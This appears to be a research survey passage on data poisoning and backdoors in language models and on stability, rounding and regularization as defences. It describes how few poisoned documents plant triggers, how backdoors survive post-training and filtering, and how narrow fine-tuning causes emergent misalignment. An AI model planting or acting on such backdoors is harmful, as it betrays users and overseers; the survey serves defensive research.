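# Trading the precision of learned decisions for stability under small changes in training data

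## Training data, behaviour and what counts as a small shift

A training procedure uses a set of examples to adjust a machine-learning model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so different examples lead to different weights. Most of these differences are harmless, but a change to a small part of the training data, whether accidental or made by an attacker, can alter behaviour that people rely on, such as whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request. Researchers in several fields have studied ways to limit a model's resolution, meaning how finely a learned result can vary with the training data. A coarse result can take only a few distinct values, or responds only weakly to any one example. It is less precise, but it should be more stable when the data change slightly.

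### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and compute the loss, which measures the mismatch between its predictions and the tokens that actually follow. They then compute the gradient, which lists how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and move every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each training example affects the model through its gradient.

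Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Further stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant. We can compare the sizes of these stages in the Olmo 3 models because the Allen Institute for AI released all the data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected material on subjects such as mathematics and code, then a stage for handling long documents. Next comes supervised fine-tuning, which continues the next-token training on prompts paired with good answers. For the chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, this stage used 2,152,112 prompts, of which 110,295 (about 5%) were safety prompts from three datasets.

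The next stage is preference tuning, which uses 259,922 prompts, 26,671 of them on safety. Each example now pairs a preferred answer with a dispreferred answer to the same prompt. According to *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), which reuses this data, the safety pairs teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with a cyberattack, but still answer harmless questions that merely contain sensitive words.

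Earlier systems turned preferences into behaviour in two steps. Developers first fitted a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can do both jobs. Direct preference optimization (DPO) keeps a frozen copy of the model from before the stage, the reference, and scores an answer by how much more probable it has become since:

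r(answer) = β · log( probability under the model / probability under the reference )

The constant β controls how strongly the method holds the model near the reference. For each pair the loss is

−log σ( r(preferred) − r(dispreferred) ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Lowering the loss raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The size of the push differs from pair to pair, because the gradient carries the factor σ( r(dispreferred) − r(preferred) ). That factor is one half at the start, when model and reference agree. It sinks towards 0 for pairs that the scores already put firmly in the right order, and climbs towards 1 for pairs in the wrong order.

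Suppose a model has largely learned to prefer refusals, and someone swaps the two answers in a handful of safety pairs. The scores now disagree with the labels on the swapped pairs, so those pairs get close to full weight while most of the correct ones get little. We can't tell from the formula alone how many swapped pairs it would take to reverse a real model's preference.

Developers often add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and the order of the stages varies. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning, whereas Apertus 1.5, an open model from Swiss institutions, had reinforcement learning before DPO. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe one more stage that aligns the smaller of their two models with a published charter of principles. A corrupted preference pair may therefore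 come near the end of a model's training, or much more training may follow it.

*LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a model by freezing its original weights and training a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a weight matrix with n_out rows and n_in columns, the adapter is the product of two thin matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable values as r × (n_in + n_out) for an adapter of rank r, compared with n_in × n_out for the full matrix. With both dimensions at 4,096 and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 values instead of 16,777,216. Although an adapter has fewer trainable values, each can still be any number, so low rank alone does not limit how far one example can move the model.

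### From a score to a decision

A model's probabilities vary smoothly, but a user sees the model either refuse or comply. The software around the model either takes the most likely token each time or draws one at random, with a setting called temperature controlling how random the draw is. Some models are so close to the boundary between refusing and complying that random draws can produce either response to the same prompt. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a work on safety training across languages, sampled three answers to each harmful prompt at temperature 0.8 and formed a preference pair when the same model had produced both a refusal and an unsafe answer.

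If the software always takes the most likely option, its decision depends on a threshold. With two options the threshold is 0.5, so scores of 0.51 and 0.99 for refusing both lead to a refusal. The margin is the distance between the score and the threshold, which is 0.01 in the first case and 0.49 in the second.

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* gives an example small enough to check by hand, using a far simpler kind of model. Thirteen training points lie on a line, each white or black. The learner finds the best place to cut the line, which is at 10, and labels a new number by the majority on its side of the cut. Nine points lie on the lower side, seven white and two black, so the number 5 scores 7/9 for white, about 0.78. Removing any two training points leaves the best cut in the same place. The score rises to 1 if both black points on the lower side are removed, and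 falls to 5/7, about 0.71, if two white ones there are removed. The label stays white whichever two points are removed, because white points still outnumber black ones on that side.

Checking this by brute force takes 92 rounds of training, one for each dataset that can result from removing zero, one or two points. With 1,000 points and up to ten removals, it would take about 10^23 rounds. That is too many to run, so several of these fields look for proofs that cover all the altered datasets at once.

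### Poisoning, backdoors and how to score them

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, removing or altering training examples to change what a model does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters directly. Limits on how a model depends on its data can help only against data poisoning.

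*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes indiscriminate poisoning, which raises the overall error rate, from targeted poisoning, which changes the result on particular inputs. A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger, so ordinary testing tends to miss it. In early attacks on language models the trigger was often a meaningless string such as "cf". *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), which covers 65 papers, found that later attackers used a writing style or a sentence structure. It also found that nearly all of the attacks insert or substitute text, and poisoning by deletion has had little study.

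The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which a poisoned model does what the poisoner wanted. Fendley and colleagues define it as the mean of a success function that gives each poisoned test input a value from 0 to 1, so a partial success can count in part. If an attack is meant to make a model comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger, and the model complies with 80 of 100 such requests, the rate is 80%. The rate means little without a baseline, because a model that complied with 75 of the same requests before the attack has hardly changed.

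Researchers usually report it alongside clean performance, which is how well the poisoned model does on unaltered inputs, and the poison rate, which is the share of the training set that the attacker altered. One hundred bad examples would make up about 0.005% of Olmo 3 Instruct's fine-tuning prompts but about 0.4% of its safety preference prompts. Only experiments can show whether the number of bad examples or their share determines the effect.

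### The distance between two datasets

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) measures a change in training data by the size of the symmetric difference between the clean and altered sets, which is the number of examples that appear in one but not the other. Adding or deleting an example counts as 1. Replacing or editing an example counts as 2, because it removes one example and adds another. For instance, changing {a, b, c} to {a, b, d} removes c and adds d, so the distance is 2. When a dataset contains duplicates, the distance counts each copy added or removed, a version that *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) describes.

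Neighbouring datasets differ by the smallest change a definition considers, but papers define that change differently. The question comes up most in work on differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one example barely changes the probability of any training outcome. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) defines the change as adding or removing one person's data. Other papers define it as replacing one person's data with another's. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) acknowledges that work in the field often glosses over the choice. It argues that the choice matters only slightly, because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so the main privacy parameter at most doubles. *Beyond Membership* (2025) adds that this generic conversion gives looser bounds than a calculation for the specific algorithm.

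A replacement is one deletion plus one insertion, so a proof that covers nine insertions or deletions covers four replacements. This factor of two is easy to miss when comparing guarantees across fields.

### Three kinds of small shift

The simplest small shift is a change to a few training examples, whether from labelling errors or an attacker with limited access to the data. The distance between the original and altered datasets is then literally small, and most of the mathematics covers this case.

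A second kind of shift is the corruption of one whole source. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that organisations typically rely on crowdsourcing or open communities for instruction data and struggle to vet it. Cinà and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which was meant to learn language from its users and learned offensive statements. Such a shift is small only if one counts sources. The WildJailbreak dataset supplies 49,965 of Olmo 3 Instruct's fine-tuning prompts, which is 45% of the safety category. If someone rewrote the whole dataset, only one of 22 sources would change, but the distance between the original and altered training sets would be nearly 100,000.

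One remedy is to count changes by source instead of by record. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) defines neighbouring datasets at the level of users, so all of one user's records are added or removed together, and the same definition would work for a website or a dataset. This is much harder for the training procedure to satisfy, because the model may then depend only weakly on anything that a single source contributes. In Olmo's case, one source contributes nearly half of the fine-tuning prompts on safety.

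In the third kind, content alters a behaviour that it looks unrelated to. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, argues that discussion of AI in the training text shapes how well aligned the resulting model is. Fendley and colleagues describe a related result, in which 100 to 500 politically slanted answers gave a model a slant that extended beyond its training examples. Distance is a poor guide to such shifts because the examples may be numerous and genuine. The shift is small only in the sense that a person reading the examples would not expect them to affect, say, refusals. Filters for harmful content will tend to pass them, and capping each example's influence may not help much if thousands of examples push the model in the same direction.

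### Changes to the input are a different problem

Many well-known attacks on chatbots change the input and leave the training data alone. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions, and in a prompt injection the attacker hides instructions in text that the model will process. A training-data shift instead changes the model while the input stays the same. Protection against one kind of change does not imply protection against the other. For example, a model could still refuse the same requests after any change to a hundred training examples, yet comply when one of those requests is cleverly reworded.

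Vassilev and colleagues note that a backdoor attacker needs to control both the training data and the test input, because the trigger has to appear in each. Backdoors still belong with the training-data problem, because the planted behaviour enters through training.

### Where resolution can be limited

Alignment-relevant behaviour is behaviour that bears on whether a model acts as intended and safely, such as refusing, warning or deferring. The central question is whether limiting resolution can make such behaviour harder for a small shift to flip, and how much capability would be lost.

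Refusing a plainly dangerous request is a coarse decision that thousands of examples teach together, so it should not depend on any one of them. But good refusal behaviour also requires finer distinctions. The safety pairs in Olmo's data are partly meant to teach the difference between dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound similar, and a learner too coarse to pick up that difference would refuse too much or too little.

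Developers can limit resolution in four places. The fields that study these places rarely cite each other, and a guarantee for one place does not apply to the next without further argument.

- Each example's influence. The training procedure caps how far any one example can move the weights, for instance by clipping its gradient and adding noise.
- The vote. Developers split the training data into disjoint parts, train a separate model on each and take the majority answer. An added or deleted example reaches one model and so can change one vote; a replacement can change two.
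- The weights. Quantization represents each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it to one of a few values, and a small change in the data may disappear in the rounding.
- The reported result. The system rounds its final output to a label or to the nearest point on a grid, so a small difference in the underlying score shows only when it crosses a boundary.

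## Experiments in which little data changes a model's behaviour

A model needs more protection when less data is enough to change its behaviour. In one large pretraining experiment, 250 documents were enough to do so.

### A few hundred documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as many tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus and ran every combination with three random seeds, producing 72 models.

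The poisoned documents created a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the team generated text with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. When the trigger raised perplexity by 50, the text was visibly broken.

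The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which was no less vulnerable even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

Gibberish is easy to measure but has little to do with alignment. Souly and colleagues tested a more relevant behaviour, compliance with harmful requests, by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. Some training examples showed refusals of harmful requests, an equal number showed compliance when the request contained a trigger, and the rest were harmless instructions. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely affected the attack success rate, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.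 The model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger. The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service.

### Narrow examples with broad effects

Those poisoned examples openly displayed the behaviour they taught, but training data can also change behaviour that it doesn't display. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise of Nazis and dangerous medical advice among the results.

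The original experiment had two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the flawed code but gave the users a legitimate reason to ask for it, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley and colleagues therefore suggested that the flawed code causes broad misalignment when it implies that the assistant has bad intentions.

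Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect in GPT-4o by training it on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Each dataset again held 6,000 examples. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is a problem for anyone who relies on human reviewers to catch bad data.

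The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions and the model. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), the original rate of 20% came from eight questions that the original team picked afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters on insecure and on secure code, using two random seeds for each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned on the insecure code with both seeds. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect grew with size across all the models (correlation 0.67). Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models, but the subject of that advice overlaps with the test questions about safety and harm.

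Far fewer examples can make a model adopt a persona. In a follow-up on "weird generalization", Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each answer was harmless on its own; one named Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 prompts asked for the same unusual answer format. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models on this data and asked for their names in that format, 31% of the replies identified the model as Hitler, and 11% of the answers to general test questions were misaligned. Without the format, the model behaved normally.

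### Signals that a reader cannot see

Someone who read all 90 of those answers together might guess whose they were, but the training data in subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered, contains no such clues. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. A filter discarded every answer that was not a plain list. They kept 10,000 of 30,000 answers and used them to fine-tune a student that started from the same base model as the teacher. They trained a control student on lists that the model had written without the instruction.

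The students often picked up the teacher's preference. The team also tested preferences for politicians, which produced the largest effects. Qwen2.5-7B students named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred him, against 0.06% for the control. The effect was smaller in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B, and for three animals the Qwen students named the target less often than the control did. *Beyond Owls* (2026) extends the effect from preferences to a skill. Training on number-like data with no visible connection to letter counting raised a student's accuracy at that task from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misalignment this way.

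Inspecting the lists would hardly have helped. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate the teacher's lists from the control lists, and it scored 0.53, where guessing scores 0.5. Draganov, Dur and colleagues found in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that some poisoned data also survives filtering. When van der Weijden and colleagues restricted the teacher to one-digit numbers, the transfer grew stronger, although they had expected the coarser data to weaken it.

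Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the base model that teacher and student share. In its simplest form the argument takes three lines. Call the shared weights θ and the teacher's weights θ + d, where d is a small change that includes the new preference. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the base model's by about J·d, where J lists how the output responds to each weight. A student that starts at θ and takes one gradient step to match that output, under squared error, moves in the direction JᵀJ·d. The overlap between this step and d is

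dᵀJᵀJ·d = |J·d|² ≥ 0.

So the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Training on number lists can move the student's weights towards the teacher's, and so give the student the teacher's preference.

Transfer does not require a shared base, at least in small models, as Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. Early experiments had suggested otherwise, because they found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo varied the starting weights, the order of the pretraining data, the corpus, the size and the architecture, and found some transfer in every case. With number lists, transfer was usually much weaker between different models. When student and teacher came from the same model, 97% of students beat every control, and among those the probability of naming the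 target animal rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points. When both the starting weights and the data order differed, 19% beat every control, and among those the median rise was 0.8 points, though the largest was 61.1. A shared base gave no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token instead of from finished lists. Developers use that method to train smaller models from larger ones, so it would be unwise to rely on different base models to prevent transfer.

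### Count against percentage

Earlier work on pretraining described the amount of data an attacker could control as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For the largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments, 0.1% would have been about 155,000 documents of the length they used, over 600 times as many as were enough for their attack to work.

A likely reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger. Each poisoned example pushes the weights towards the planted response, and the clean examples push them in other directions without undoing that change. Souly and colleagues tested the effect of the number of poisoned examples by resuming the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model and teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched about equally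 often. The attack needed more examples when many fell into one batch, the group of examples behind a single weight update. They suspect that the attack's success depends on the number of separate updates that include poisoned examples.

Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to always answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. Mixing in 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction reduced the poisoned lists to less than 5% of the data, but the student then answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

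They offer a simple regression as a possible explanation. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so these examples determine only their combined contribution. With these examples alone, the model attributes the German to the task, and an ordinary chat question, which has no number task, doesn't produce German. The clean examples contain the task without the German, which pushes the task's contribution towards zero and increases the contribution attributed to the name.

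Poisoning still requires a minimum number of examples. In another of their experiments, the poison consisted of bird names from an 1838 book that are no longer in use. Training on these names can lead a model to answer as if it lived in the 19th century. When Gemma-3-4b was trained on 600 such examples and 20,000 clean ones, 77.3% of its answers to prompts with the trigger name showed this persona. With 100 such examples in a dataset of the same total size, 7.7% did.

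Some effects depend on the percentage of poisoned data. Draganov and colleagues trained Gemma-3 to express fondness for Catholicism, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as the same percentage in a larger dataset, 4,000 among 10,000. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how random corruption harms a model's general quality. If ε is the poisoned fraction, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text is roughly C·ε^a, where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained.

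Neither of these effects involves a trigger, so the clean examples bear on the same behaviour as the poisoned ones and counteract them. This would explain why the outcome depends on the balance between the two. Nobody has tested this explanation across all these settings, but one result of Dubiński and colleagues fits it well. When they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, the chat suppressed misalignment in general but had almost no effect on misalignment that was conditional on the prompt's format. On plain questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the mix was insecure code. When the prompt asked for the answer in a format like that of the code examples, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%.

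### Whether later training removes the change

Most of these experiments tested a model right after the harmful training, but real models often go through several more stages of training. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, but they found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor.

Some changes are easy to reverse. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in supervised fine-tuning gave an attack success rate above 90%, but clean preference tuning with DPO then deactivated the backdoor. Wang and colleagues report that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Misalignment may also be avoidable by stopping training early, which crudely limits how far the data can move the weights. In five of the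 seven affected training runs that Schreiber and Goldstein examined, stopping early prevented misalignment and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the coding task.

However, misaligned behaviour can remain even when ordinary tests no longer show it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign examples. The model looked aligned on plain questions, but with a code-like format it gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without that format.

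A backdoor from pretraining can also survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to train them as agents that run commands on a computer. The poison associated file paths containing a certain company's name with a command that runs an attacker's script. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. By this generous measure, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, ended at 13.1%.

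DPO may have removed one backdoor and left the other intact because the clean preference data in both cases concerned harmful requests. The first backdoor changed how the model handled such requests, whereas the second changed which commands it ran.

The finding about 250 documents may not apply to such attacks. In this corpus, 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with a rare string as the trigger, the final agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. Producing gibberish or switching to German is a simple response to a fixed string, and harder behaviours may need many more examples. Hu and colleagues kept the corpus size fixed, so we cannot tell from their results whether these harder cases depend on the number of documents or on their share of the corpus.

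### What a limit on single examples could catch

Suppose a training procedure guarantees that adding one example changes a model's refusal score on any request by at most c. Adding k examples then changes the score by at most k·c, so a refusal with margin m stays a refusal as long as k·c is smaller than m. With 250 examples and a margin of 0.4, c has to be below 0.0016.

If the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the data, the defender's target k stays the same as the dataset grows. A larger dataset could make that target easier to meet, because each example could reasonably have less influence, but ordinary training does not reduce that influence. On inputs with the trigger, the influence of 250 documents stayed about the same while the clean data grew more than twentyfold. The training procedure would therefore have to limit each example's influence, which is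 the idea behind testing DP-SGD against backdoors.

A guarantee against k examples protects only against attacks that use k or fewer. The attack of Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents, so a certificate that covers ten insertions would not have helped. One that covers 250 insertions would have stopped the attack on any request it applied to, including requests that contain the trigger. If the poisoned documents had replaced clean ones, the certificate would have needed to cover 250 replacements. Even 250 is not a safe minimum, because a better-designed poison might work with fewer, and the Hitler persona took only 90 examples. In the persona's case, a certificate has an advantage over a filter, because its guarantee holds however innocent the examples look.

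The 6,000 coding examples and the 10,000 number lists, by contrast, were each an entire fine-tuning set. A procedure that guaranteed almost the same model after someone replaced all 6,000 examples would learn almost nothing from fine-tuning. Capping each example's influence would weaken the useful lessons along with the harmful ones, though it might help somewhat if a few examples cause most of the harm. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, but which ones matter most depends on the model.

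For these cases, counting changes to the training data by source is more promising than counting them by example, since all 10,000 number lists in the subliminal learning experiment came from one teacher model. A rule that limits what a model can learn from any one source needs other sources for comparison. For example, one defence against subliminal learning keeps only what models from different sources agree on.

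## Rounding, algorithmic stability and replicability

A guarantee that one training example can change a refusal score only slightly must come from how the system learns or how it reports its result. The simplest method is to round the result, and a plain average is enough to show the effect of rounding.

### Rounding a mean

If an attacker replaces k of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as n people's ratings of an answer, the mean moves by at most k/n, because each replacement changes the sum by at most 1. With 10,000 ratings and ten replacements, the mean moves by at most 0.001.

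Now suppose the system reports only the nearest point on a grid with spacing w. It shifts the whole grid by a random offset between 0 and w, which the attacker doesn't know. Rounding adds an error of at most w/2. The report changes only if a boundary between two grid cells lies between the old mean and the new one. Boundaries are w apart and their position is random, so a gap of size d (smaller than w) contains one with probability d/w. Since d is at most k/n,

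chance that the report changes ≤ k/(n·w).

For the 10,000 ratings, the chance that the rounded result changes is at most 1% with a grid spacing of 0.1 and at most 10% with a spacing of 0.01. The coarser grid is more stable, but its largest rounding error is 0.05 instead of 0.005.

Rounding replaces many small movements with rare large ones, but it does not reduce the expected movement. When the unrounded mean moves by d, the rounded report changes with probability d/w, and each change is a full step w, so the report moves by (d/w)·w = d on average. Someone who wants an accurate average therefore gains nothing from rounding. Making changes rare does help when the choice is between refusing and complying, because that choice cannot change by a small amount.

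### Boundaries and margins

The 1% is an average over all positions of the grid. For a particular grid, the outcome depends on how close the mean is to a boundary. If a boundary is at 0.5 and the mean is 0.4995, ten well-chosen replacements can move the mean to 0.5005, which is certain to change the report. If the mean is 0.45, the attacker needs at least 500 replacements. In general, k replacements cannot change a report if the mean is more than k/n from the nearest boundary.

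An attacker who knows the grid can push the mean towards the closer boundary, which doubles the chance of success in the example to 2%. They can also choose which request to target. A chatbot handles so many different requests that some will have scores close to the boundary wherever it lies, and the attacker only has to find one of them.

The grid is hard to keep secret because every report is a grid point. Anyone who knows the spacing can work out the offset from a single report, so the system would need a new offset each time. Most systems don't hide the boundary. A model that refuses when its score exceeds 0.5 has one fixed boundary, and so does a majority vote, which rounds a share of votes to a yes or no. Quantized weights usually use a fixed grid too. In all of these cases, protection against small changes depends on how far the value is from the nearest boundary before rounding.

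### A leaderboard that ignores small improvements

Machine learning competitions have tried coarse reporting. On Kaggle, participants submit predicted labels for a test set, and a public leaderboard shows how well they match the hidden true labels. A participant who submits often enough can fit the hidden labels without getting any better at the task. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a simple method in which the participant submits k random lists of labels, keeps those with an error below one half, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. Each list kept agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these advantages. With n hidden labels, the apparent error falls below one half by an amount that grows as √(k/n), although the final list is useless on new data.

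Kaggle rounded its scores to 0.00001, which is far too fine to prevent the attack. The attack works at any rounding up to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, or about 0.016 for 4,000 labels.

The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's alternative, has a step size η. When a submission beats the participant's best score by more than η, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old one. The leaderboard's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so this bound depends on the number of submissions, k, only through its logarithm.

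Reporting scores at lower resolution leaves far fewer possible response histories, and the proof counts these to bound how much a participant could learn. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so they can improve by η only about 1/η times, and a history of t responses fits into (1/η + 2)·log₂(4t/η) bits. With η = 0.05 and 1,000 submissions, that is about 360 bits. Exact scores on 4,000 labels have 4,001 possible values, so 1,000 of them can carry up to about 12,000 bits.

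In an experiment with 4,000 hidden labels, the attack strongly biased Kaggle's scores, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected by chance. The tested version of the Ladder chose its step with a statistical test and reported the scores it released almost exactly, to within 1/n. Its protection therefore came from withholding small improvements, and rounding contributed little.

When Blum and Hardt reran a real competition with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, the loss of precision had little effect on the rankings. Among the top ten, two entries swapped places in the final ranking and three changed places on the public leaderboard, and none of these differences was statistically significant. However, the Ladder assumes that participants don't open extra accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels needed for a given accuracy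 grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

The Ladder limits overfitting from repeated queries to a fixed dataset, so it does not address poisoning, which changes the data. The closest parallel to the Ladder's setting in alignment is a developer who compares many training runs on one safety test and keeps the run that scores best. A Ladder-style rule could stop the developer from mistaking a lucky score for a real improvement, though Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder only on competitions.

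### Uniform stability

Rounding and the Ladder act on a result after the system has computed it, whereas uniform stability limits the learning itself. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) defines a learning algorithm as having uniform stability β if removing one example from any training set changes the loss on any input by at most β. Replacing an example changes the loss by at most 2β, because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition.

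The definition was intended for predicting errors on new data. If β shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is now the number of training examples, the error on the training set is a good guide to the error on new data. But the definition covers every training set and every example, including any that an attacker might choose, so replacing k training examples changes the loss on any input by at most 2kβ.

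Regularization, which adds a penalty for large weights, provides such a guarantee for simple models. Suppose the model computes a score by multiplying each feature of the input by a weight and adding up the results. The learner looks for the weights θ that minimize

average loss + λ·|θ|²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Assume that each input, as a list of features, has length at most 1 and that the loss changes by at most 1 when the score changes by 1. Assume also that the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, as a function of the weights. The penalty then makes the bowl steeper, so moving a distance D away from the minimum raises the objective by at least λD².

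Let D be the distance between the best weights with all n examples and the best weights without one of them. Each set of weights is at least λD² worse than the other on the other's objective. The two objectives differ only by the removed example's loss divided by n, and that loss differs by at most D between the two sets of weights. Adding the two inequalities gives

2λD² ≤ D/n, and therefore D ≤ 1/(2λn).

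Removing one example can thus move any score by at most 1/(2λn), which is the guarantee c from the previous section. With 10,000 examples and λ = 0.1, one removal moves a score by at most 0.0005, and 250 replacements move it by at most 0.25, so a refusal with a margin of 0.4 would stand. With λ = 0.01, the bound for the same attack is 2.5, and the guarantee no longer covers that refusal.

Regularization also worsens the fit to the training data. Bousquet and Elisseeff point out that a stable learner has to accept a significant number of errors on that data. A strong penalty also shrinks the scores, and therefore the margins. For the loss that support vector machines use, max(0, 1 − y·score) with labels y of +1 or −1, a sufficiently strong penalty keeps every score below 1. The best weights are then the sum of all the inputs, each multiplied by its label, divided by 2λn. Doubling λ then halves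 both the influence of each example and every score, so flipping a decision takes as many examples as before. Regularization can make a decision harder to flip only while it reduces the influence of single examples faster than it reduces the margin.

The same difficulty appears if the loss counts errors. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that β can then only be 0 or 1, and that it is 0 only if the learner ignores its data. They instead use a loss that rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the score's margin on the correct side falls from γ to 0. If removing one training example moves scores by at most c, this loss has uniform stability c/γ, so the guarantee here also depends on a wide margin.

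A linear filter that scores requests using fixed features can satisfy these assumptions, but a language model cannot because its loss is not convex in its weights.

### Why average stability misses backdoors

Bousquet and Elisseeff also define weaker kinds of stability. Hypothesis stability limits the average change in loss over random training sets and random inputs. Error stability limits only the change in the model's overall error, so changes in opposite directions cancel. If removing a training example makes a model wrong on 1% of inputs and right on another 1%, the overall error stays the same although 2% of the answers have changed.

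Neither measure is much use against a backdoor. Suppose a trigger phrase appears in one of every million ordinary requests, and a poisoned model gets every request containing it wrong. The average loss rises by at most one millionth, but the loss on a request with the trigger can rise from 0 to 1. Uniform stability includes this larger rise because it covers every input, whereas the weaker definitions and tests of clean performance measure an average.

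The nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example, can be stable on average but unstable on particular inputs. With 10,000 training examples, removing one changes the answer on at most 0.01% of inputs on average, because each example determines the label only of the inputs closest to it. But an attacker who plants one wrongly labelled example next to a chosen input controls the answer there, with little effect on average stability.

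### Gradient descent

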